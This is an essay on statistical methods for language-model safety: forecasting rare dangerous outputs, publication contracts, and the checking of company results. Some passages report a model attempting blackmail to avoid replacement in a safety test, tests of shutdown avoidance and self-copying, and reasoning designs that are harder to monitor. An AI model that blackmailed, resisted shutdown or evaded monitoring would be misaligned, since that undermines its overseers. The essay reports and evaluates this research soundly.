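Other statisticians try to catch false answers instead of explaining them. Ji and colleagues describe a test that, with high probability, lets through no more than a chosen share of a model's false answers, such as 5 per cent. Setting it up requires a random sample of questions with known answers, and future questions must come from the same source. The guarantee covers only false answers, so a useless test that rejected everything would satisfy it. The researcher therefore also has to report how many true answers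 get through.

Conformal prediction lets a model return a set of possible answers with a known chance that the right one is among them. A researcher might take 99 questions with known answers and score how badly each right answer fits the model's predictions. For 90 per cent coverage, she uses the 90th smallest score as a cut-off, and on a new question she keeps every candidate answer that scores no worse. The set will contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce large sets. This guarantee holds if the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that shuffling all 100 would not change their probabilities. It fails when people ask different kinds of question from those in the sample, as attackers do. The 90 per cent is also an average over all questions, so coverage could be 95 per cent on ordinary questions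 and 50 per cent on a rare, dangerous kind. The method is harder to apply to free text, because the words in a sentence depend on one another and a model can phrase an answer in countless ways, and Ji and colleagues report that some researchers have restricted it to multiple-choice questions. It does not require access to the model's internals, so a university researcher can often calculate the scores by sampling answers through an API.

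### Do language models need statisticians?

Su thinks that language models need more from statistics than they have had. He uses "statistics" to mean methods that estimate something people can interpret and attach an uncertainty to it. He doesn't use the broadest sense, which covers any program that learns from data, because it already includes language models.

Su points out that language models depend heavily on data and produce random output, which is what statisticians usually study. He also thinks nobody can work out from first principles what a large model will do. Physicists can often predict behavior from known laws, but biologists rely more on statistics because they understand less of the mechanism. Su thinks language models are closer to biology in this respect, and he expects this to remain true of the best models because companies improve them by trial and error faster than anyone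 can explain them. Some researchers are trying to trace the calculations inside models, but he considers their results so far local and partial.

The computer scientist Ben Recht took an opposing view in a blog post. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025) suggests that the disagreement may be partly about wording. Su asks in his title whether language models "need" statistical foundations, but argues in his abstract that they would "benefit" from statistical contributions. On the same blog, Jessica (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, recommended Su's essay as an introduction but found little detail on specific applications.

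Showing that statistical methods help AI research is much easier than showing that AI research needs them. Donoho and colleagues acknowledge that engineers built today's language models with little use of the complex statistical models that earlier researchers had designed for language. They urge statisticians to work on AI, but not necessarily in the ways that leading statistics journals have favoured. The journals they name include the *Annals of Statistics*, which published the watermark paper.

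Su has a stronger case where theory exposes a fault in a standard method. To train a chatbot, companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit their choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula gives each answer a score, and the chance that a person prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two scores. If the gap is one, a person has a 73 per cent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer.

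But suppose that two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This happens if a third of people rank the answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. Collecting more data would not change this. Su cites his own work with colleagues on this problem as evidence that current training does not represent the full range of human preferences.

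His essay also includes statistical methods that statisticians did little to develop. The Chinese company DeepSeek built speculative sampling into its V3 model to generate text faster. A small model drafts several words, and the large model checks them in order. The large model accepts any word to which it gives at least as high a probability as the small model did. If it gives a word half the small model's probability, it accepts the word half the time. After rejecting a word, it draws a replacement by a rule that gives the finished text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone. Statisticians know this technique as rejection sampling, but researchers at Google and DeepMind worked out how to use it for language models.

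A company can also hire its own statisticians, or other people who know enough statistics. Miller was at Anthropic when he wrote about error bars, Kalai works for OpenAI, and Aaronson designed his watermark while working there. Company scientists can test unreleased models and talk to the people who train them. Su worries that computer scientists will solve many of these problems first, because younger computer scientists often have substantial statistical training. He fears their methods will be less rigorous and that better ones may not replace them later.

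That is a reasonable concern, though he has an interest in the answer. A research award from Meta helped pay for his essay. Stats & Data Science Views' *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics* (2025) announced a special issue of the journal *Stat* on language models, which he edited with Zhang and David Banks of Duke. Much of the case for statisticians comes from a small group who already do this work.

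University statisticians have more to offer on problems that take years to solve and may never improve a product, such as finding the best possible watermark test or forecasting failures too rare for an ordinary test to catch, than on routine calculations. Anthropic can calculate a paired standard error without outside help. A company whose watermark test works well enough has little reason to pay for a proof that another is better, especially if its competitors could use the result for free. University statisticians are paid to publish such results, so they can spend two years on the proof.

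## One joint study in detail: forecasting rare failures

A model that gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 dangerous requests could still fail up to 0.3 per cent of the time. This figure comes from the usual rule, which divides three by the number of tests. The rule works because a model with failure rate r has a (1 − r)^n chance of passing n independent tests. When r is small, this is close to e^(−nr), which falls to 5 per cent when nr is about 3.

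By this rule, a company would need three million safe answers in a row to show that its model fails less than once in a million requests. Published tests are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. That result is consistent with a failure rate of one in 930 runs.

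*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., February 2025) proposes a way to use 1,000 queries or fewer to forecast the worst that a model will do in up to 100,000. Eight of the ten authors worked at Anthropic. The others were Mohammed Mahfoud of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper does not record who did what, so readers cannot tell how much of the statistics came from Fithian. Anthropic's own summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, credits the company's Alignment Science team and does not mention Mahfoud or Fithian.

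### How close a safe answer came to danger

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. Suppose one query has p = 0.1 and another has p = 0.000001. A tester who asks each once will probably get two safe answers and see no difference, but a tester who knows p can see that the first query is 100,000 times more likely to produce the behaviour.

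Many queries that get no harmful answer in an ordinary test still have some chance of getting one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

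Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from these probabilities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest p among all the queries that users send.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with a p above some threshold, such as 0.5.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one dangerous answer if users send each query once.

The aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If users send a million queries and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

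### Extending a straight line

All three forecasts depend on the largest values of p, and a small test probably misses the very largest. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate with extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to estimate floods higher than any on record. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* explains that the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem describes extremes, whereas the central limit theorem describes averages. If someone repeatedly takes the highest of many independent measurements, and those maxima settle into a stable pattern after rescaling, the theorem allows only three kinds of pattern. Jones and colleagues assume that their maxima follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

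The researchers first turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p of 0.0001 gives a score of −2.22, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.37. Every score corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation cannot produce a probability outside that range.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ, which statisticians call the survival probability. For a Gumbel distribution centred near μ with spread β, S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)). At high scores the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − e^(−x) is almost equal to x when x is tiny. So log S(ψ) is close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line:

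log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that one query in n exceeds. At that score S(Q) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ + b, and therefore:

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Converting Q back into a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

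In an invented example, a company tests 1,000 queries. The top 1 per cent have a p of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1 per cent have a p of at least 0.001, so −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the straight-line trend continues, −log p falls by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the query | −log p | p | How the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
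| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | Forecast |

The formula gives the same result with a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. The company has seen no query that works more often than about once in 1,000 attempts, but it should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to work about once in 50 attempts.

The theorem does not guarantee the straight line, since it allows two other patterns. Jones and colleagues defend their choice partly by suggesting that searching more queries for the worst one resembles training a language model for longer, and language models improve steadily as companies use more computing power to train them. The analogy is loose, and their experiments are much better evidence. Even when the maxima approach a Gumbel distribution, the line may bend. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point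 out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that this happens with ordinary bell-curve scores.

### Testing the forecasts

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological subjects. For each, the team generated 100,000 queries using a version of Claude that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. The team removed any query that contained the key word of the answer, then measured p for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had only their initial training.

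For most of these measurements, p was the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. The team calculated it from the model's word probabilities. This p understates the real danger because it leaves out other wordings of the same information. To forecast the behaviour frequency, the team used the probability of the key word alone, given the start of the sentence.

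The team split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that represented real use. It made a forecast from each small set and compared it with the results from the large one. It also tried a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the small set instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last row comes from an experiment on misaligned choices, such as avoiding shutdown.

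| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better in every row, but an error of 1.7 is still a factor of 50. Small mistakes in the slope can cause errors this large when p is very low. Suppose that −log p is 50 for the top 0.1 per cent of queries. If it falls by a fifth each time that share shrinks tenfold, it will be 32 for the top 0.001 per cent. If it falls by three-tenths, it will be 24.5, and p will be about 1,800 times higher.

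For safety, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. The straight line underestimated the worst query 34 per cent of the time, and the log-normal method 72 per cent. A company worried about false reassurance should prefer the straight line, though it overestimates two-thirds of the time and so will also cause false alarms. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the best way to estimate rare outputs in small models depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates. A company should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate before it chooses a method.

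Anthropic highlights the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, of which 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72 per cent. The team had 100,000 queries on each subject, enough for only one such test per subject and model, so the 86 per cent is based on at most 76 forecasts. Some of the misses were probably large. Forecasts from 1,000 queries to 90,000 had an average error of 1.2 powers of ten. If 86 per cent of those were also within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a typical factor of about 300 or more.

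In a smaller experiment, the team looked for useful instructions in any wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries 100 times, or 500 times for subjects where dangerous answers were rare, and the team counted the answers that contained a key word, which could include refusals. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 answers, the lowest observable p above zero is 0.01, which leaves much less room for error than in the main experiment. When p stayed below 0.5 in the small set but exceeded it in the large one, the forecast gave a correct warning 75 per cent of the time. That figure does not include false alarms.

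The experiment on misaligned choices tested how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. The team generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer writes to give a model its role, and asked the model 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For the worst system prompt, the straight-line method's average error in p was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The straight line's advantage was much smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, where no prompt in the small set had made the model prefer the bad option, which is when a company most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open conversation.

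The forecasts were less useful for deciding how to search for dangerous queries. The team tested whether they could show when to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model and when to spend it on fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63 per cent of 223 cases, compared with 54 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy was higher when the choice mattered more, at 79 per cent when one option's worst query was over 100 times more likely to work than the other's.

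### What Anthropic supplied and what an outsider can repeat

The experiment on dangerous information used material that Anthropic does not give the public, including the base versions of two Claude models and a version trained without refusals. It also required the exact probability of a chosen sentence, however unlikely, which public API access to a closed model rarely provides. An ordinary customer who sent 1.9 million queries about weapons and dangerous chemicals would probably lose their account long before finishing. The paper does not say whether Fithian or Mahfoud had direct access to any of this material.

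An outsider can repeat the method on open-weight models, many of which come with a base version. The paper gives the instructions used to write the queries, the sentences whose probabilities the team measured and the rule for fitting the line. A statistician could fit the line on a laptop. She could not check the published figures for Claude, but she could test whether other models' scores also follow a straight line.

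The subject matter is another obstacle. Schwarzer and Niekum, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, replaced the chemical and biological experiment with a game in which a model must not reveal a password, because repeating the original would have meant releasing material with dangerous uses. The password is harmless, so they could publish their code.

### When the line is wrong

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, though they accept that attackers may adapt to the model. They also give no error bars for their forecasts, even though each forecast is based on only ten scores.

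The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a million times as many. The team argues that this requires only a little more extrapolation because the line is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but its experiments cannot show whether the line stays straight beyond the range they covered.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail over much shorter extrapolations. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven open-weight models they tested. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

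Their analysis suggests why the Claude forecasts did better. Chance errors in the ten highest scores tend to make the forecast too high, which fits the pattern Jones and colleagues observed. A bend in the line can make it too high or too low. Test sets that lack a rare, dangerous kind of query make it too low, even when test and real queries come from the same source. For example, if one query in 100,000 uses an unusual trick, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it, but a million real queries will include about ten. In the Claude experiment, one set of instructions produced all 100,000 queries on a subject, so the queries probably varied less than real users' prompts.

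Since no formula can recover information that the test lacks, Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. This can backfire because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early version of the password game, the forecasts improved but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. When they blocked changes that would raise the risk, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 and the worst leaks became much rarer. A gentler version reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether this would work on a leading commercial model. Niekum also works at Amazon, but the paper describes the research as university work unconnected to the company.

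### Better estimates of each probability

Other researchers have worked on measuring p itself. Before the Anthropic study, the non-profit Alignment Research Center had compared ways to estimate the chance that a model outputs one particular rare word. Jones and colleagues call this work, described in *Low probability estimation in language models*, the closest to their own. They suggested using importance sampling, one of the methods the center had tested, to estimate p with less computation for dangerous answers in any wording.

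Angell and colleagues have since done this on open-weight models. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. So if 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each counts as one-thousandth, the estimate of p is 0.2/1,000, or 0.0002. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct counting needs. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project helped pay for the work.

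They also found that p depends heavily on wording. One hateful request had a p of about one in a million on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but a polite paraphrase had a p of 0.19. A test that includes only one wording of each dangerous idea can therefore miss most of the risk. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to forecast the highest p in a new set of queries. The forecasts were accurate, but the new set was only a little over twice the size of the test set, so this is weak evidence about forecasts for 100 times as many queries.

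Reichherzer and colleagues estimate even rarer failures by comparing a model before and after safety training. The training changes the probability of each word, and they reverse that change step by step, going past the original model until failures become common. They then measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the safer model. In 37 of 41 tests, their estimate was within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of answers.

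The method needs the probability of every word from both versions of the model, so a university researcher can use it only on an open-weight model whose developer released both versions, or one she fine-tuned herself.

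## What can be published about proprietary systems, and what others can check

A university team that needs a company's model or data usually has to agree with the company on what it may publish before it gets access, and it has no standard contract to start from.

### A contract that separates science from business

In the spring of 2024, a university team set out to train an AI negotiator on millions of real negotiations from an online marketplace. The lawyers exchanged dozens of drafts of an agreement over several months. The first gave the company "all results, reports, analytical models, inventions, software or methodologies developed during the research", which would have included the team's own training code and any paper about it.

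In *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations*, Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026) turned the final agreement into a template for other projects. Bergemann and Ghili work at Yale, and Mekel-Bobrov works at eBay. Under their rule, the company owns anything trained on its private data, but the academics keep a licence to evaluate it and report what they find. The university may release anything else.

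The marketplace team could therefore release the negotiator's architecture (the model's design before training), which contains nothing from anyone's conversations, along with the training code and a version trained on simulated negotiations. The company had to keep control of the version trained on real negotiations, because a trained model's weights can reveal its training data. A model often assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, so someone with the weights may be able to work out whether a particular conversation was in the training data.

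The template has three main provisions:

- The parties list what counts as "The Science". In the marketplace agreement, this meant equations, architectures, descriptions of algorithms and figures containing no company data, along with untrained models and models trained only on public or simulated data.
- The company owns every model trained on its data. The university may run these models, measure their performance and publish the findings, but may not distribute or sell them.
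- The university releases the science under a permissive licence. The company may use it for any purpose without paying.

The same rule applies to fine-tuning. If the team trains a public model further on company data, the original weights remain public and the new version belongs to the company.

Before the team publishes, the company has 30 days to check that no figure or table contains private information. It may ask for a delay of up to 90 days if the paper describes something the company could patent. If the delay starts when the review ends, the team waits 120 days at most. The company can review the paper but can't block it by calling the listed science confidential.

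Bergemann and colleagues argue that scientists must help write these contracts, because lawyers alone cannot tell which parts of a project contain traces of the data. The marketplace negotiation supports this argument, since the dispute ended when the researchers wrote the definition of the science. They go too far when they also claim that researchers who have released their code have no remaining incentive to compete with the company. Many companies sell products built on code that anyone may copy, and a professor could start another such company.

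### Where the template fails for safety research

Safety findings usually concern the trained model, which the template gives to the company. Suppose a statistician develops a way to estimate how often a chatbot gives real users dangerous help, and finds 200 cases per million conversations. Her method is science under the template, so she can release it, but the figure of 200 comes from the company's model and its users' conversations. Her licence lets her publish findings, but the company may search her tables for proprietary information and could argue that the failure rate qualifies. The protection for "The Science" would not help her, because a table of failure rates contains company data.

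She could reduce this risk with a contract that explicitly allows her to publish failure rates, their margins of error and the number of tests. She should also ask for a clause that treats the company's silence after 30 days as consent. If the company refuses, she will at least know before spending two years on the project.

The template is also based on the assumption that private data are what a company most needs to protect. Bergemann and colleagues call their boundary an established industry norm, and point out that companies published the designs of AlphaGo, GPT-3 and PaLM but kept the trained weights. These companies had reasons other than private data to keep the weights, such as the cost of producing them and the products they could build with them. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on games from a public server and games the program played against itself, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on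 text from the public web. Under the template, the university could release a model trained only on public data, because the model would count as science.

Leading AI companies now often withhold the designs too. Mint's October 2026 story *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the internal designs of OpenAI's models as one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic keeps its architectures even from METR's embedded team, because it thinks the risk of a leak is too high. Under a contract that requires the release of architectures, these companies would have to publish something they do not show their most trusted evaluators.

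The template therefore suits a marketplace or a bank better than the developer of a leading language model. An AI company could still use it for a narrow project if the contract left the company's own architecture off the list. One such project would be a study of the company's conversation records using a method the university had invented.

The only evidence for the template is a working paper about a single agreement, and one of the paper's three authors works in industry. They say joint projects often fail but do not count the failures, and they have not tested whether the template would help other universities reach agreement faster. The case does show how much a company may claim in a first draft, and that researchers can get those terms changed.

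### Clearance inside the company

When a company scientist is a co-author, the employer has good reason to check the draft for users' private information, inventions it wants to patent and instructions that would help criminals. Disputes are more likely when the employer also objects that a paper would help a competitor or embarrass the company, because the scientist can't fix that by removing a name or a dangerous prompt.

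Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as saying that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

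According to Berkowitz, in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that the rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Early notice would help a university partner, who could choose another question before a student had spent a year on the first. But the number of published papers does not show which ones the company held back. In Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers say the company withheld work in which Google's own models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

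These accounts all come from one newspaper report, whose sources were mostly anonymous. They agree that the embargo existed, but outsiders cannot tell how many papers it delayed. Six months is twice the longest patent delay in the Yale template, and the embargo did not depend on a patent.

Companies can also delay safety documents they have promised the public. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. A simplified six-page card followed three weeks later. During those weeks, people outside Google could use the model but could not compare its behaviour with Google's own test results.

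In December 2025, WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy and that this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that the economist Tom Cunningham had left in September after growing frustrated, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he then joined METR.

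Both accounts could be true. A team that takes on more work in support of company policy may publish fewer critical papers even if nobody forbids them. To settle the matter, an outsider would need a list of the papers staff proposed and a record of what happened to each. The dispute concerned jobs and the economy, so it is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats research on dangerous answers.

### After scientists leave, and when they talk to outsiders

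Some restrictions on what researchers can say continue after they leave a company. In October 2026, two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind in Britain disclosed a contract clause that banned them from criticising Google for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, had signed his agreement in 2024. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some feared it would stop them from warning the public about AI.

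A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later, Google said it had removed the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts, but existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as one about a crime or a danger to health and safety. That protection may not cover an ordinary paper showing that a model gives more dangerous answers than its competitors. A statistician whose co-author has left such a company should therefore ask what the co-author signed.

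Company scientists also take a risk when they discuss unpublished work with outsiders. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang after investigating a leak about its model designs. The company told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account and deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

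According to Mint, the case partly concerned Korbak's and Balesni's contacts with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who denies being the source of any leak. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from the document he shared. OpenAI objected to the use of Signal, a private messaging app, though it said this was not its only reason. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the company's evidence. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for such conversations. With such rules, a company scientist could explain a problem to a university statistician without guessing what might count as a leak.

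### Commercial secrets and dangerous information

A company may withhold a safety result because publication would help someone misuse its model, or because it would help a competitor or drive away customers. These reasons often apply to the same paper, but rarely equally to every part of it.

| What the researchers want to publish | Could it help someone misuse the model? | Why might the company have a commercial objection? | What could they publish safely? |
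|---|---|---|---|
| The rate of dangerous answers | Only slightly, by pointing to the weakest model | Customers may choose a competitor | The rate and its margin of error |
| Prompts that get round a safeguard | Yes, until the company fixes the flaw | Bad publicity | The type of attack and how often it worked, with the prompts later |
| The rules of a safety filter | Yes, because people could write requests to avoid them | Competitors could copy the filter | The share of dangerous and harmless requests it stops |
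| The model's architecture | Little, unless the reader can train a large model | Competitors could copy the design | How the design affects people's ability to monitor the model |

A company that worries only about misuse could withhold the prompts and publish the failure rate. If it withholds both, it is probably protecting its sales as well. The prompts become less dangerous once the company has fixed the flaw in every model it offers, though they may still work on another company's model. The failure rate, however, may embarrass the company for as long as it sells the product.

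The reported DeepMind cases fit a commercial motive better than a concern about misuse. A paper showing that Google's model scores worse than a competitor's would be little help to people who want to misuse AI. A paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models might help them, and Google could have had good reason to hold it back until OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses. But a fixed six-month embargo doesn't suit that purpose well, because OpenAI might need six days or a year.

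The motives for withholding an architecture are the hardest to separate. Developers look for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons. OpenAI used this text to investigate how hundreds of its agents had worked together to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a different architecture could let a model reason for longer while writing less down. This could make the model more capable and harder to monitor, so both competitors and safety researchers would want to know about it.

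In September 2026, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". Readers could not check either claim without details of the design. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, AI companies' most valuable secrets may also be relevant to risk, and this overlap was a sticking point in their negotiations with evaluators. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research let OpenAI withhold information for "IP protection" as well as security. If OpenAI gave the reason for each omission, readers could at least see how often it was protecting intellectual property.

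### A literature with more attacks than defences

An outsider who breaks a chatbot's safeguards can usually publish the result without the company's data, but the engineers who strengthen those safeguards may have to keep their work secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this can make published research appear to contain many attacks and few defences, even when companies have defences in use.

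Zhang collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, removed duplicates and sorted them by their main contribution. The reviews cited 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, or 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. Of another 21 surveys, 15 gave enough information to calculate a ratio, and the average was 2.15.

The smaller gap, in the first set of reviews, would disappear if companies had withheld just 126 relevant defence papers, about one for every four published. Nobody knows how many such papers exist. As evidence that company defences rarely become public, Zhang cites a review whose authors knew of no industry defence against several ways of copying a model. But outsiders cannot tell whether such defences are unpublished or were never built.

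The ratio has other causes too. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model once, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many kinds of attack without making the model much less useful. Defences also tend to take more resources to build and maintain. In Zhang's first set, security conferences and journals published 2.1 attack papers for each defence paper, while AI conferences and journals published 1.12. Company secrecy alone would not easily explain that difference, so reviewers' preferences probably matter too.

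The choice of reviews also affected the result. The five most one-sided reviews each dealt with a particular kind of attack, and one of them cited 34 attacks for every defence. Reviews of a defensive technique tended to cite more defences than attacks. Zhang acknowledges that equal numbers are not a sensible target, and that a young field may need to understand its threats first. The counts establish an imbalance in the cited literature, but not how much of it comes from company secrecy.

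An academic who relies on published work can still draw the wrong conclusions when companies keep their defences secret. Suppose she finds an attack that beats all six published defences. She might conclude that commercial chatbots are vulnerable, when a company already uses a seventh defence that stops the attack. Or she might spend a year reinventing that defence. The company could prevent both mistakes by publishing how well its defence works against a standard set of attacks, without explaining how it works.

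### When another team gets a different result

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional user in a safety test. The model had read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. Scale, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran a similar test before Anthropic released its method. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* reports "notably different results".

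Scale had to write its own emails. In its first version, the model immediately identified the story as a test. The team changed the names, added routine messages and made the incriminating emails less obvious, until the model's written reasoning no longer mentioned a test. In Anthropic's version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether it was in a test, and it answered that it thought so 65 per cent of the time.

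The two tests differed in other ways. Anthropic's model worked on a simulated computer desktop, while Scale's received only text. Anthropic also told the model that every alternative to blackmail was impossible or had already failed. Any of these differences could have changed the result, and so could Scale's repeated rewriting. Scale showed that a test based on the same story can produce a different result, which makes it risky to describe blackmail as a general tendency of the model, but it did not show that Anthropic's finding was wrong. With the original prompts, a team could change one feature at a time and find out which one mattered.

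A reader who has the original prompts may still be unable to repeat a test if the company has changed the model. Suppose a paper reports 20 dangerous answers to 1,000 requests, and a reader who sends a new set of 1,000 requests six months later gets 35. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.73 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The company may have retrained the model or loosened a filter, the reader's requests may have been harder, or she may have counted vague answers as dangerous when the original team did not.

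Solaiman and colleagues point out that users may not know what other software sits between them and a model, so a reader may not notice that a filter has changed. Once the company retires the model, outsiders can no longer ask it new questions. They can still reanalyse any answers that the first team saved, to check whether the team counted the dangerous ones correctly.

### What each remedy restores

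Researchers and companies have several ways to make such results easier to check, and each restores a different part of the evidence.

| Remedy | What a reader can check | What the reader still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a fixed version of the model available | Whether the same requests produce a similar failure rate | Results that depend on private data |
| Other researchers repeat the study on open-weight models | Whether the method works and the pattern appears elsewhere | The figures for the company's model |
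| The team releases its code and synthetic data | Whether the analysis works as described | Whether the real records matched the description |
| A third party examines the confidential material | Whether an outsider with access accepts the conclusion | The confidential evidence itself |

The most direct way to check a claim about a commercial model is to test a fixed version of it. In the example with 20 and 35 dangerous answers, the reader could send the original requests to the original version. If she got about 20 dangerous answers again, she could send the same requests to the current version and measure the change. The company would have to preserve the filters, hidden instructions and settings as well as the weights, or the comparison would mix their effects with those of the weights.

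Keeping an old model available costs money, because it occupies processors that could serve paying customers. The model may also have weaknesses that the company has fixed in newer ones. A company could deal with both problems by offering old models only to registered researchers, on a few days each month. It could promise to keep any model that appears in a published safety study available for two years, long enough for another team to notice the paper, find funding and repeat the work.

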